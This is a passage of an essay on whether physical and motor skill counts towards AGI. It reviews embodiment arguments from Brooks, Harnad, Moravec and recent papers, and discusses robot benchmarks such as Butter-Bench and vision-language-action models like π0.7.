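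The formula suggests when a changed system still counts as the same agent. The rule π may use everything in its history, but nobody may replace the rule halfway through. A system therefore remains the same agent if it improves through its own experience, but not if engineers rewrite it. This would be awkward for companies that constantly update their products, but a contract could require them to freeze the system before the test.

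The fairest test would give the system as many attempts and hours as a human beginner gets with the same arm, and report its success rate at several points along the way. Physical practice is also expensive, because someone may have to mop up a chemical or replace a broken part after a failed attempt. *Physical AI* notes that a simulation can restart from a saved state, but physical systems have no cheap and exact way to reset.

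### Strange intelligence

The alternative to lending the system a body is to stop using a single label for its intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence nearly as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. But they deny that it can be measured on a single scale from subhuman through human to superhuman.

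They argue that there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and that any system does well in some and badly in others. Giving a system an overall score means sorting tasks into types, weighting the types and combining the results, and there is no single correct way to do this. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible model will give it a very different figure. Clerk and Rigger are a small example, because their ranking reverses when the weight given to the arm changes.

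Using human beings as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because a standard built around what people do well mostly reflects one species' strengths. People can't sense electric fields in water, for example, or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest calling an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours. They expect AI to be "strange", better than people at some things and worse at others in combinations we aren't used to. Their examples of tasks that are hard for AI include some that require manual dexterity. They agree that grasping with five fingers takes intelligence, but they see no single underlying ability that it shares with solving word puzzles.

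Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one odd failure is weak evidence about a system's general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may otherwise be excellent, and optical illusions fool people too. Similarly, we can infer little about the expert's legal ability from its failure with knots, or about how it would handle rope from its success in law. They would drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

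This argument applies to a system that fails at a single task or a small range of tasks. A system that can't physically handle any object fails at a much wider range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can describe it as less general with respect to physical tasks, but people who count physical work towards AGI would agree.

The argument also depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated. If every system that mastered law were also good with rope, a single score would lose little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, and say the loss depends on abilities being weakly correlated. Experiments are needed to measure these correlations, which may differ between people and machines.

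An arbitrary scale can still be useful. Governments measure inflation with a published basket of goods and use the result to adjust pensions, even though no basket is uniquely correct. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a good case that intelligence has no natural scale, but people can still agree on one for a particular purpose, provided they remember what they chose to include.

### Levels of embodied AGI

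A scale for physical ability already exists. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, define embodied AGI as embodied AI that interacts in a human-like way and performs varied, open-ended tasks in the real world as well as people do. They propose five levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the robot can do | Range of senses | Responds in real time | Human-like cognition |
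|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One well-defined task, such as grasping, even in new surroundings | Partial | No | No |
| 2 | Tasks that combine simpler actions it already knows, such as grasping and then cutting | Partial | No | No |
| 3 | Many kinds of task, but not reliably new ones | Full | Partly | No |
| 4 | A broad range of tasks it has never met | Full | Yes | Partial |
| 5 | A wide range of people's daily needs | Full | Yes | Yes |

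In May 2025, Wang and Sun placed existing robots between levels 1 and 2. For example, one system could grasp objects under new lighting and against new backgrounds, but could do nothing else.

A buyer learns much more from these levels than from a statement that a system is or isn't AGI. But the levels don't measure physical skill alone, so a buyer interested only in that needs a different scale. Level 5 requires human-like cognition, which includes self-awareness and an understanding of social relationships, so a robot that could do every household job perfectly would not reach it without them. A robot plumber that could mend any pipe but couldn't hear would not reach level 3, which requires a full range of senses. Wang and Sun treat embodied AGI as the overlap between AGI and embodied AI, so it makes sense for them to include mental abilities.

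Like any single scale, the levels can also hide differences between a system's abilities. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of embodied AI in healthcare, proposes its own five levels, based on perception, learning, generalisation and interaction with people. It acknowledges that a system may not fit neatly into one level, because its abilities in the four areas can differ. A nursing robot might perceive its surroundings at level 4 but generalise to new tasks at level 2. Separate grades for the four areas would describe this robot better than an overall level 3.

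### Physical AGI

The Shanghai monograph names a different goal, "physical AGI", as the eventual aim of physical AI. It defines physical AI as an artificial system's ability to perceive physical conditions, represent how its actions will affect them, and intervene through physical equipment, using feedback to correct itself. Digital AI instead works directly on text, images, software and other data. A digital system may correctly explain how to pick up a glass but be unable to judge its weight or notice when it begins to slip.

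Physical AI and embodied AI overlap, but neither includes the other. Embodied AI is about how an agent's body shapes what it senses and does, and the agent may exist only in a simulation. Physical AI has to affect the real world, so Clerk and Rigger's simulated arm would belong only to embodied AI. A system that monitors a city's traffic and adjusts the signals as the queues move could count as physical AI without having a single mobile body. The monograph's real example is a program that controlled the magnetic fields shaping the plasma in a fusion reactor.

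If physical AGI is equally broad, it may not need anything like a hand. A system that could learn to run ports, power grids and chemical plants might be a better candidate than a household robot, even though it couldn't tie a shoelace. People who value generality for its effect on the world may welcome this, but those who want to know when machines will be able to nurse patients will find "embodied AGI" closer to what they mean.

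Physical AI also differs from universal intelligence in what is assessed. Legg and Hutter treat a robot arm as part of the environment, so a program may have the skill before anyone connects it to an arm. The monograph assesses the whole system of computing, sensing and moving parts, so a program that plans movements well may be an important component but isn't physical AI by itself. On this point the monograph is closer to Bennett. Its approach is better for deciding whether to let a machine operate in a hospital, while Legg and Hutter's is more useful for deciding whether it is worth buying robot arms for an existing program.

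### When someone needs a yes or no

With separate labels, two people can agree that a system is a weak AGI and that the best robots are at level 2, instead of arguing about whether "AGI" has arrived. A law school and a nursing college can each plan around the label relevant to it.

But suppose a contract says that a licence ends when the developer achieves AGI, and the developer has a system that outperforms people at all desk work but can't control a robot. With separate labels, the court can describe the system accurately, but it can't tell from them whether the licence has ended. The parties could have written "weak AGI *or* embodied AGI", which would end the licence when either was achieved, or "weak AGI *and* embodied AGI", which would end it only when both were. They would also have needed to choose a level of embodied AGI.

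Forecasts have the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters give weak AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and physical AGI a 30% chance. The chance that both arrive by then could be anything from 0% to 30%, and the chance that at least one does could be anything from 60% to 90%. Embodied AGI in Wang and Sun's sense is simpler, because any such system is by definition an AGI. If every such system also counts as a weak AGI, a 30% chance of embodied AGI means a 30% chance of both and a 60% chance of at least one.

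People who write new contracts, laws and forecasting questions can avoid most of this by stating which tasks count, what equipment the system gets and how much practice it may have. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view allows for this, since they treat generality as relative to the goals and environments that interest us, and the parties to a contract can specify which ones interest them. An existing contract that uses only the term "AGI" is harder to interpret, because somebody has to decide what the parties meant, and a more detailed description of the machine can't settle that.

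## The view that intelligence needs a body

Some researchers go further than counting physical work towards AGI and claim that intelligence itself needs a body. This can mean at least three things:

1. Bodily action is part of what intelligence is, so a system that can't act through a body isn't intelligent, however good its answers are. Call this the action claim.
2. Intelligence can develop only in something that has a body, although it may outlast the body. This is the development claim.
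3. Symbols mean nothing to a system unless it has had some contact with the things they stand for. This is the grounding claim, "grounding" being the link between symbols and those things.

Each claim in the list is weaker than the one before it. If acting through a body is part of intelligence, nothing can become intelligent without one, so the action claim implies the development claim. The reverse doesn't hold, because the paralysed sailor may have needed a body to learn about knots but can still think about them. The grounding claim doesn't mention a body, and a camera might provide enough contact with the world.

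### Building intelligence from the body up

In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI research had started with the wrong problems. Early mobile robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route through the model and only then moved. They were extremely slow, even though they used the most powerful computers available and worked in rooms their designers had simplified. They spent most of their processing time on perception and model-building, and little on planning. One robot, the Cart, failed because shadows moved with the sun and caused errors in its estimate of its own position.

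Brooks's argument for a different approach runs as follows:

1. Evolution took much longer to perfect perception and movement than to add the activities we usually regard as signs of intelligence, such as reasoning.
2. Perception and movement are therefore a necessary basis for higher intelligence.
3. Most of what people do each day is routine activity in a changing world, not planning or solving problems.
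4. A robot can manage such activity without a complete internal model if it keeps checking its sensors. In Brooks's phrase, "The world is its own best model."
5. Engineers should therefore build simple but complete robots that work in ordinary rooms, and add one layer of behaviour at a time, testing the robot at every stage.

His own first robot, Allen, worked this way. It did better than the Cart at comparable tasks and needed much less computation.

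Brooks gave two reasons why the robots had to be physical. The first is that a designer who works in simulation can assume difficulties away. Once a robot has a real body, he wrote, many apparent problems turn out not to matter, while details of perception and action that seemed trivial become major obstacles. The second is that a program that reasons from an encyclopedia can explain the meaning of each entry only through other entries, and Brooks thought that only physical contact with the world could end this chain of explanations.

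The first reason is about good engineering, and the second supports the grounding claim. But Brooks also came close to the action claim. He wrote that a robot's intelligence comes partly from its sensors, its situation and its physical connection with the world, and not only from its computer. He cited Herbert Simon, another pioneer of AI, who remarked that an ant's path across a beach is complicated mainly because the beach is. Brooks was more cautious about whether a mind could exist without a body. He said only that the human mind's connection with the world is so strong that arguments treating it as isolated "may not be correct".

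The argument from evolution to engineering is weak because evolution shows only one order in which intelligence can arise, and others may be possible. Brooks himself warned that copying evolution might be a distraction, since it patches together whatever already works. He also called the success of his approach an empirical question, and some evidence has appeared since 1991. Language models never learned to walk, yet one of them wrote the software to operate Anthropic's robot dog. Engineers therefore do not have to master perception and movement before a machine can program. Someone who agrees with Brooks can reply that the models learned from text written by people who could walk, and that they still handle rope badly.

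### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem of meaning its usual name, the symbol grounding problem. Suppose you know no Chinese and have only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition you look up leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad thought a person might conceivably learn Chinese as a second language this way, as people have deciphered ancient scripts, because she could draw on her first language and her experience of the world. He thought nobody could learn a *first* language this way. A program that only manipulates symbols is like someone trying to learn a first language from the dictionary, since it has no other language or experience to draw on.

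His solution was to connect some of the symbols to things directly. A system would learn from its sensors which features distinguish horses from other animals, and attach the word "horse" to whatever has those features. It would do the same for "stripes". If it were then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise the first zebra it met. The word "zebra" gets its meaning from the other two, so only a basic vocabulary has to be connected to things directly.

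A system with a fixed camera and a good learning program could in principle detect horses and stripes without legs or hands, so the zebra example supports the grounding claim but neither of the stronger ones. Words like "slippery" and "heavy" are harder to learn by looking because they describe what happens when someone handles a thing, although a system might learn to recognise these properties by watching people drop things.

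Harnad's argument resembles Searle's Chinese room but has a narrower target. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad was attacking only programs that follow explicit rules for symbols, whereas Searle was also attacking neural networks. Harnad even proposed using neural networks to solve the problem. Language models are neural networks, so his original argument doesn't apply to them directly. But it is still fair to ask the same question about a model that has only text to learn from.

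### The Total Turing Test

Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, also proposed a harder version of the Turing test, called the Total Turing Test. He argued that we judge whether other people have minds by what they do, since nobody can observe another mind directly. People do much more than exchange typed messages; they also recognise objects, pick them up and move among them. To pass, a machine must therefore be able to do everything people can do with objects and with each other, and people must be unable to distinguish its behaviour from a human's. In a later paper, *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad placed the two tests on a scale, calling the typed version T2 and the robotic version T3.

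Harnad claimed that the robotic test is immune to Searle's argument. The Chinese room works only because Searle can do everything that the program does without understanding Chinese. But a machine that appears to see must have sensors that turn light into signals. If Searle receives only the signals, he isn't doing everything the machine does, so his failure to see doesn't show that the machine can't see. If he also does the sensors' work by looking at the objects himself, he sees them, so he is no longer an example of someone who does what the machine does without seeing.

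This shows that Searle's method can't prove such a robot has no mind. It doesn't prove the robot has one either, and Harnad agreed that no test could. Blind people obviously have minds, but Harnad thought researchers should model the normal case first, and he doubted that a mind could survive the loss of every sense. His test is therefore a guide for researchers, not a definition that excludes people who can't do everything in it.

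For weak AGI, the more important part of his paper concerns the ordinary typed test. Harnad suspected that no machine could pass even this test unless it also had the abilities that the robotic version requires, perhaps only in "latent" form. He pointed out that many species can act on the world without language, but none he knew of has language without being able to act. He also found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects forever based on "hearsay". If he was right, leaving physical tasks out of a test would make little difference, since only systems with physical skill could pass.

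*Peeking Behind the Screen* extends this idea into an objection to Turing, arguing that only something with a human body and a human life could pass the standard test if the judges were rigorous enough. The test would then be like a strength test that requires people to lift a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but the test would not measure the strength of anyone who failed. Similarly, a machine might fail the standard test because it has never burned its tongue or worn tight shoes, even though neither experience has much to do with intelligence.

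Language models have since passed some versions of the Turing test without having a body. That counts against Harnad's suspicion but doesn't refute it, because his version lets the judge ask about anything, for a lifetime if he likes. It shows that a system can do much more with hearsay than he expected.

### Recent arguments against language-only systems

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science, makes several arguments in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). The first is that a truly general AI must be able to solve problems that arise in physical reality, such as repairing a car, preparing food and untying a knot. This is the familiar argument about range, which doesn't depend on whether thought needs a body.

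Spiegel next argues that such problems can't be turned into the manipulation of symbols. People can play the board game Othello with pen and paper, because the counters only stand for positions, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. But this shows only that sweeping requires physical equipment. A robot's control program also receives numbers from sensors and sends numbers to motors, so it manipulates symbols of a kind. Spiegel makes a stronger point when he says that people's *descriptions* of the world leave out much of what a system would need to know to sweep a floor.

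The rest of the case concerns what language models learn. Some researchers believe that a model trained to predict text ends up with an internal model of the world that the text describes. Part of their evidence comes from Othello. Researchers trained a network on lists of legal moves and found that they could work out the position of the counters from its internal states. Spiegel has two objections:

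- A list of Othello moves determines the whole board, but there is no reason to think that a written description determines the whole physical world.
- The network had picked up rules that don't hold in every game. One was that square B4 must be empty if B4 hadn't appeared in the list before A4. Such rules suggest that it had learned the patterns in its training data better than the game.

He suspects that language models have likewise learned a vast set of rules about words. People know that "the fridge is in the apple" is absurd because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system could instead learn a rule of grammar that allows apples to be in fridges but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every case, and its answers would make it seem to understand.

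Spiegel calls this a conjecture. It is hard to test because the two explanations predict different answers only when the question is new. A system with a separate rule for each pair of objects should fail when asked about a pair that never occurs in its training text, or about a fridge the size of a matchbox. If a system answers such questions correctly, the rules it has learned must be general enough to track size, and it is then unclear what they lack compared with knowledge of size. Imperfect rules would not settle the question, since people also rely on rules of thumb that sometimes fail.

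Spiegel also doesn't think that adding pictures and movement to a language model will solve the problem, at least in the near term. Developers usually train separate components for text, images and actions and then connect them. Spiegel argues that this cuts links that are natural to people, for whom reading is a kind of seeing. He would prefer a single system of perception for text, pictures and video, and a single system of action for writing, handling objects and moving around. This is a practical form of the development claim. He argues that developers will get further by starting with embodied interaction, but not that they could never succeed otherwise.

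Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, go further and call embodied AI a foundation for AGI. They draw on the psychologist Linda Smith's "embodiment hypothesis" that human thinking develops through interaction with the physical world, as when infants learn about physics by handling things. They also cite Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who argued that a body's shape, weight and friction help to produce intelligent behaviour directly. But the paper is a survey and doesn't compare systems that developed with and without a body. Its examples include a cleaning robot that learns where dirt collects and a rescue robot that adjusts to the terrain. Because those jobs are physical, the examples can't show that an AI needs a body for non-physical work, such as a lawyer's.

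Jiang and colleagues sometimes call embodiment the most promising path to AGI and sometimes call it essential. Only the second claim would rule out other paths. Their principles, such as adapting to a changing environment and learning from experience, also apply to a share-trading program, which has no body.

The survey also cites Turing as holding in 1948 that true machine intelligence must develop through physical engagement with the world. According to Brooks, however, Turing's report that year said that a machine would need a body for some purposes, particularly learning languages, but judged language learning too dependent on "sense organs and locomotion" to be feasible. Turing recommended that researchers start with games and code-breaking because these need little contact with the outside world. He was right that games were a good place to start, but learning language turned out to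 require less of a body than he supposed.

### Carried kittens and children who cannot walk

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on whether a body has to act in order to learn. They raised ten pairs of kittens and controlled what the kittens saw. According to Bermejo and colleagues (2020), each pair spent three hours a day in a lit carousel, where one kitten walked freely and a mechanism connected to it carried the other. Both received equivalent visual stimulation, but only the walking kitten's own movements changed what it saw.

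Held and Hein then tested whether each kitten put out its paws when approaching a surface, blinked at an approaching object, and distinguished the shallow side of a "visual cliff" from the side with an apparent drop. The kittens that had walked responded normally, unlike those that had been passengers. Before the training, all the kittens could follow a moving object with their eyes and their pupils reacted to light, so the passengers weren't blind. Two of the passengers developed normal paw placement and cliff responses after two more days in the light.

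This supports the development claim for one kind of ability, using sight to guide movement. It doesn't show that the passengers were less intelligent, because every test measured a movement. Their quick recovery suggests that at least two of them had lacked practice and had not suffered lasting harm. For the grounding claim, the result suggests that some contact may not be enough, since the passengers had seen the same things as their partners but couldn't yet use sight to place their paws. The experiment has little bearing on the action claim, which is about what intelligence is and not how an animal acquires it.

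Children who have hardly been able to move since early life provide a better test of whether thinking depends on action. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. Children with the intermediate form can usually sit but never walk unaided, so other people carry or wheel them around. Many are also too weak to handle objects as other children do. The disease is more informative than cerebral palsy, in which brain damage may affect thinking directly as well as movement.

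Psychologists have generally found intelligence in the normal range in children with the intermediate and milder forms. These children's language also tends to develop normally, and some researchers have reported that it develops early. The evidence is less clear for the most severe form, which begins in the first months of life. Some children with this form have cognitive delays, but many have also had serious trouble breathing and spent long periods in hospital, and ordinary tests often require a child to speak or point. This makes it hard to tell how much of a delay comes from the lack of movement.

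These findings are strong evidence against any version of the development claim that requires walking or much handling of objects. They don't refute the claim that *some* body is necessary, because the children can feel, hear, see, move their eyes and usually speak, and they can get other people to bring things to them. The findings also aren't evidence against the grounding claim, because the children have plenty of contact with the world.

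These children make it hard to defend the claim that intelligence requires bodily action. Its defenders could say that looking around and speaking count as bodily action. But that requirement is so small that it is hard to explain why a program that points a camera and talks through a loudspeaker doesn't meet it. If they instead require walking and grasping, they have to say that these children lack part of intelligence, which the children's test results contradict.

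### Grounding without a body

If contact with the world is what matters, a program might get it in some other way. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept the grounding claim and reject the other two. From five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, they extract four conditions and argue that a system without a body can meet each of them:

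- Motivation. The system must rank some states of affairs above others. Predicting symbols doesn't provide a ranking, so the system has to get one from outside, for example from people's judgements of its answers. Ma and Narayanan regard staying alive as just one long and difficult goal among others.
- Prediction. Language models predict text extremely well without a body. In Ma and Narayanan's view, this condition doesn't even need grounding.
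- Understanding of causality. The system must act, see what changes and draw conclusions. Its environment needs consistent rules but doesn't have to be physical. A program can learn what a command does by running it.
- Learning from experience. The system needs a way to tell better states from worse ones and a method of reaching the better ones. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human by trial and error, without a body.

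Anything that meets all four conditions is intelligent, they argue, and none of the four requires a body, so intelligence doesn't either.

Showing that each condition is possible without a body doesn't show that all four are possible together. A chess program learns from experience and a language model predicts text, but those are two systems. To show that one system could meet all four conditions, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that works on the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. Someone tells it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells programming work and small pieces of software, compares what each brings in and expands whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers money and helps the model get past websites that block bots, but only on its instructions, so all the ideas come from the model.

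A defender of embodiment would reject several steps of the argument, most obviously the use of a helper, who has a body. Ma and Narayanan can answer that transferring money takes no bodily skill, and that a bank could let the program do it directly. A deeper objection is that the program's ranking of good and bad comes from people, whose preferences come from having bodies that get hungry and tired. On that account, the program still relies on people's bodies. This may be true, but it is compatible with Ma and Narayanan's conclusion, which is about whether the system itself needs a body.

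The list of conditions is also open to challenge. Ma and Narayanan say that physical intuition isn't necessary because intelligence means mastery of one's *own* environment, and a digital agent's environment isn't physical. But a chess program masters its own environment too, and few people would call it intelligent in any broad sense. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in a wide range of environments, some of them physical, and a system with no physical intuition would do worse in those. It might still be intelligent, but it would be less general, which matters if the subject is AGI.

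Ma and Narayanan claim that interaction solves the Chinese room problem, because the system can act and observe the results. Harnad's defenders have another objection here, which is that his own answer to Searle relied on sensors, and sensors turn light into signals rather than manipulate symbols. An agent that acts only on the internet receives only symbols. Searle could sit in the room, process every web page and send every command by the rules, and still not know what any of it meant. Anyone persuaded by the Chinese room has no reason to change their mind just because the messages come from a website. Those who were never persuaded, perhaps because they think the whole system understands even if Searle doesn't, can accept Ma and Narayanan's claim.

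Ma and Narayanan leave open whether text alone can provide grounding. They say the most common view is that it can't, but cite Coelho Mollo and Millière among those who think it can. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that a system could get grounding from somewhere, whether from text, human feedback or the results of its own actions. They also set aside the objection that computers are themselves bodies, arguing that the same computation can run on different hardware. Bennett would call this computational dualism.

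They spend longer on the objection that digital signals are too poor to convey the physical world. They point out that a recording can preserve a continuous signal exactly if it samples the signal at twice its highest frequency, and that human senses have limited resolution anyway. Programs have also learned about gravity from images alone. This is a good answer to the claim that numbers can't represent a smooth world, but it doesn't address the kitten experiment. The kittens that were carried received as rich a visual signal as their partners, but they had no control over it. A digital agent can have control, but only over the things its commands affect.

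Ma and Narayanan concede that embodied experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, and they expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies. They defend only the possibility of intelligence without a body. Someone like Spiegel, who is arguing about which research strategy will work soonest, could agree with almost all of this.

### What each claim implies for weak AGI

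If the action claim is true, an AGI without a body is a contradiction in terms. A test without bodily action would miss part of intelligence, so a system could answer every question correctly and still not be intelligent. "Weak AGI" would then describe a level of performance on a certain kind of test, not a kind of general intelligence. People might still need to prepare for such a system, since it could take over office work or break into computers whether or not it counted as AGI.

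Under the development claim, an AGI could lack a body, but only after training with one. Developers could let a system learn in a robot and then disconnect it, much like a person who becomes paralysed as an adult. This may not restrict software much, because developers can copy what one robot has learned into any number of systems that never had a body. The restriction would matter even less if a simulated body were enough, though Brooks would suspect its designers of having left out the difficult parts. The development claim is also the easiest of the three to refute. If a model trained only on text met the full standard for weak AGI, defenders of the claim would have to give it up or say that the model had developed through the bodies of the people who wrote the text. The second answer would make the claim so broad that almost anything would satisfy it.

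Under the grounding claim, a system can get its contact with the world from any adequate source, and which sources are adequate probably depends on the subject. A system can ground its knowledge of programming by running programs, and its knowledge of negotiation by dealing with customers. Its knowledge of rope might remain secondhand without cameras and force sensors. A weak AGI must know whether a knot will hold, because giving advice about knots is a cognitive task, but it doesn't have to be able to tie one.

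## Whether physical skill can be separated from thinking

Hendrycks and colleagues' reason for leaving motor skill out of AGI holds only if that skill is a property of the hardware rather than the mind. But a robot arm does nothing useful until a control system works out, many times a second, what each joint should do next. If this requires demanding information processing, a definition that ignores motor skill leaves out part of cognition as well as the hardware.

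Working out the commands for a robot's joints counts as a cognitive task in the usual sense. When a robot folds a shirt, a program uses the latest camera images to choose the joint commands for the next second. Its output is only a list of numbers, and it can do the same task in simulation, with no real cloth.

Someone who takes the cognitive view might object that a thermostat also turns a sensor reading into a command, and nobody calls that thinking. That's true, but folding a crumpled shirt takes far more computation than switching on a boiler. A better objection is that people can't do the task either, since nobody can list the angles of their joints while folding. Yet people can give a robot suitable commands by moving its controls, and some do it for a living, so the skill is in their brains even though they can't put it into words.

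Motor control therefore looks like part of cognition, but a system may have other cognitive abilities without it, just as many excellent lawyers are bad drivers. The practical effect of exempting weak AGI from physical tasks depends on whether a system that could do everything else could also control a body once someone connected it to one. If it could, the exemption would matter little, because anyone with a robot could turn a weak AGI into a full AGI. If physical skill needs separate training, weak and full AGI could arrive many years apart.

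### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known reason to expect a long gap. In 1988 he wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Like Brooks, Moravec appealed to evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do both without effort or awareness. Abstract reasoning is a recent addition, which Moravec thought might be less than 100,000 years old. On his account, it feels difficult only because humans are not yet very good at it, so a machine has less catching up to do in reasoning than in seeing and moving.

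The first half of his claim has held up well, but "impossible" in the second half was wrong. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that can make espresso, fold laundry and peel vegetables, none of which a one-year-old can do. "Difficult" is still right for the whole range of what a small child can do. Infants pick up almost anything within reach and get up again when they fall. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of twelve general-purpose models on a variety of robots, most of them simulated, in which no model got a humanoid robot up from the floor even once.

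Moravec's explanation is less convincing than his observation, because the age of an ability is a poor guide to how hard it is to build. Vision is far older than language, but computers could recognise objects in photographs well before they could write a competent essay. The supply of data may explain the pattern better. People have put vast amounts of text and pictures on the internet, but very few recordings of the commands that move a hand. Text can't easily fill the gap because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed, we know more than we can tell. For example, a cook who reads "fold in the egg whites" still has to work out how to move her wrist.

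The two explanations are compatible, since natural selection did for animals roughly what training data does for a machine. But if machines struggle because they lack data, they should acquire even very old skills quickly once somebody records enough examples. This seems to be happening. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported in an article named after Moravec's paradox that it had solved the "Robot Olympics", a series of very difficult handling tasks, by fine-tuning its latest model (giving it extra training for them). Four months later, a single version of π0.7 performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned versions on several of these tasks, including making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out. Its training data included these tasks, so the result shows progress in storing many skills in one model, but not in learning skills without examples.

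### Making coffee, part by part

Physical skill is a mixture of abilities, and some of them are much closer to ordinary thinking than others. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen needs at least five:

| Part of the task | Example | How soon the answer must come | What a language model can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Looking for a kettle if there is no coffee machine | Seconds or minutes | Most of it |
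| Perception | Recognising the machine, then locating its handle exactly | Seconds, unless something is moving | Recognition, but often not exact positions |
| Control | Carrying a full cup without spilling | Many times a second | Very little directly |
| Touch | Feeling the filter holder lock into place | A fraction of a second | An interpretation of the sensor reading, probably too late |
| Recovery from error | Catching a cup that slips, or mopping up if it falls | A fraction of a second for the catch, minutes for the mopping | A new plan, but not the catch |

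Speed accounts for much of the difference between the rows. In experiments by Berman and colleagues, a model without extra reasoning took about 2 to 8 seconds to reply to text, and usually 5 to 15 seconds if the message included one or two images. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, roughly 200 to 400 times as many as the models could give. Slow replies matter less for a robot standing at a kitchen counter, which can stop with a cupboard half open while the model decides what to do next. But it can't stop halfway through pouring, because the water keeps flowing.

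Faster computers alone would not solve the problem. Berman and colleagues paused the humanoid simulation while the models chose each command. The models had as much time as they needed but still couldn't make the humanoid stand up.

Models also have trouble perceiving exactly where things are, which explains much of their apparent clumsiness. Berman and colleagues gave models various visual aids for directing a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects made little difference. The models did better with a marker that they could move around the picture from the gripper's camera to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. With this marker, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. GPT-6 Astra similarly did much better on the *RoboARC* puzzles once it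 had the exact shapes and positions of the parts.

Touch may matter less than people expect from their own experience. π0.7 can work an espresso machine using camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, without any touch sensors. It probably gets some indirect evidence of contact, for example when a joint stops short of where it should be. Touch is likely to matter much more in tasks where the hand hides the object, such as starting a screw thread behind a pipe.

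### How a model turns images into movements

Most recent attempts to build a general robot controller use a vision-language-action model, or VLA. This is a neural network that takes in pictures and an instruction and produces movements directly. π0.7 works in four steps:

1. It receives images from up to four cameras, including recent frames, along with the joint positions, the overall task ("peel vegetables") and the current step ("pick up the peeler"). It can also receive a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image generator produces.
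2. A vision-language model with about four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, processes all this. Google had already trained this part on text and images, before it had anything to do with robots.
3. A smaller network, the "action expert", starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 successive commands for the joints. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so this is one second of movement.
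4. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new set based on fresh images. It can therefore correct its course every third or half of a second, while a simple controller handles the adjustments in between.

π0.7 learned this mainly from recordings of robots at work. Training adjusted the network until it gave a high probability to the commands that really came next, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Many of the recordings show slow or failed attempts, so people labelled them for quality and mistakes. The operator can then ask for a fast performance of the highest quality. The labels matter a great deal. In a laundry-folding experiment, Ai and colleagues found that adding lower-quality recordings kept improving a model trained with labels, but could make one without them worse.

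A language model that calls ready-made skills chooses from a menu of commands, such as "drive forward 20 centimetres" or "go to this point on the map", and other software turns each choice into signals for the motors. Almost any language model can do this without special training, but it can do only what the menu allows. If nobody has written a skill for unscrewing a jar, the model can't open one, even if it knows how jars are opened.

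Companies often combine the two methods. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind and the robot maker Figure both use a language model to plan and a VLA to carry out the plan. The planner in Figure's system has only seven billion parameters. Sharrock and colleagues infer that the VLA, not the planner's intelligence, limits demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher. This division suggests that engineers can separate physical skill from thinking, at least partly. But the separation is incomplete, because a VLA like π0.7 contains a vision-language model and needs it to make sense of the kitchen.

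### Delivering butter without hands

To test the planner alone in their own experiment, Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs used a robot so simple that it needs no VLA. It has wheels, a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, and its own software makes maps and steers around obstacles. Six language models had to use it to deliver butter.

The models tried each of six tasks five times. Five of the tasks were to find packages by the door, work out which one contained the butter, notice that the customer had moved from the place marked on the map, wait for him to take the butter, and plan a long route in stages of no more than four metres. The sixth was to make a complete delivery within 15 minutes. For comparison, three people steered the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the building beforehand.

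The people succeeded 95% of the time on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. No model detected that the customer was missing and asked where he was. In one attempt, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. In the route-planning task, the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, regardless of the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the target in three attempts out of five, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because the robot had drifted around a corner after repeated failures.

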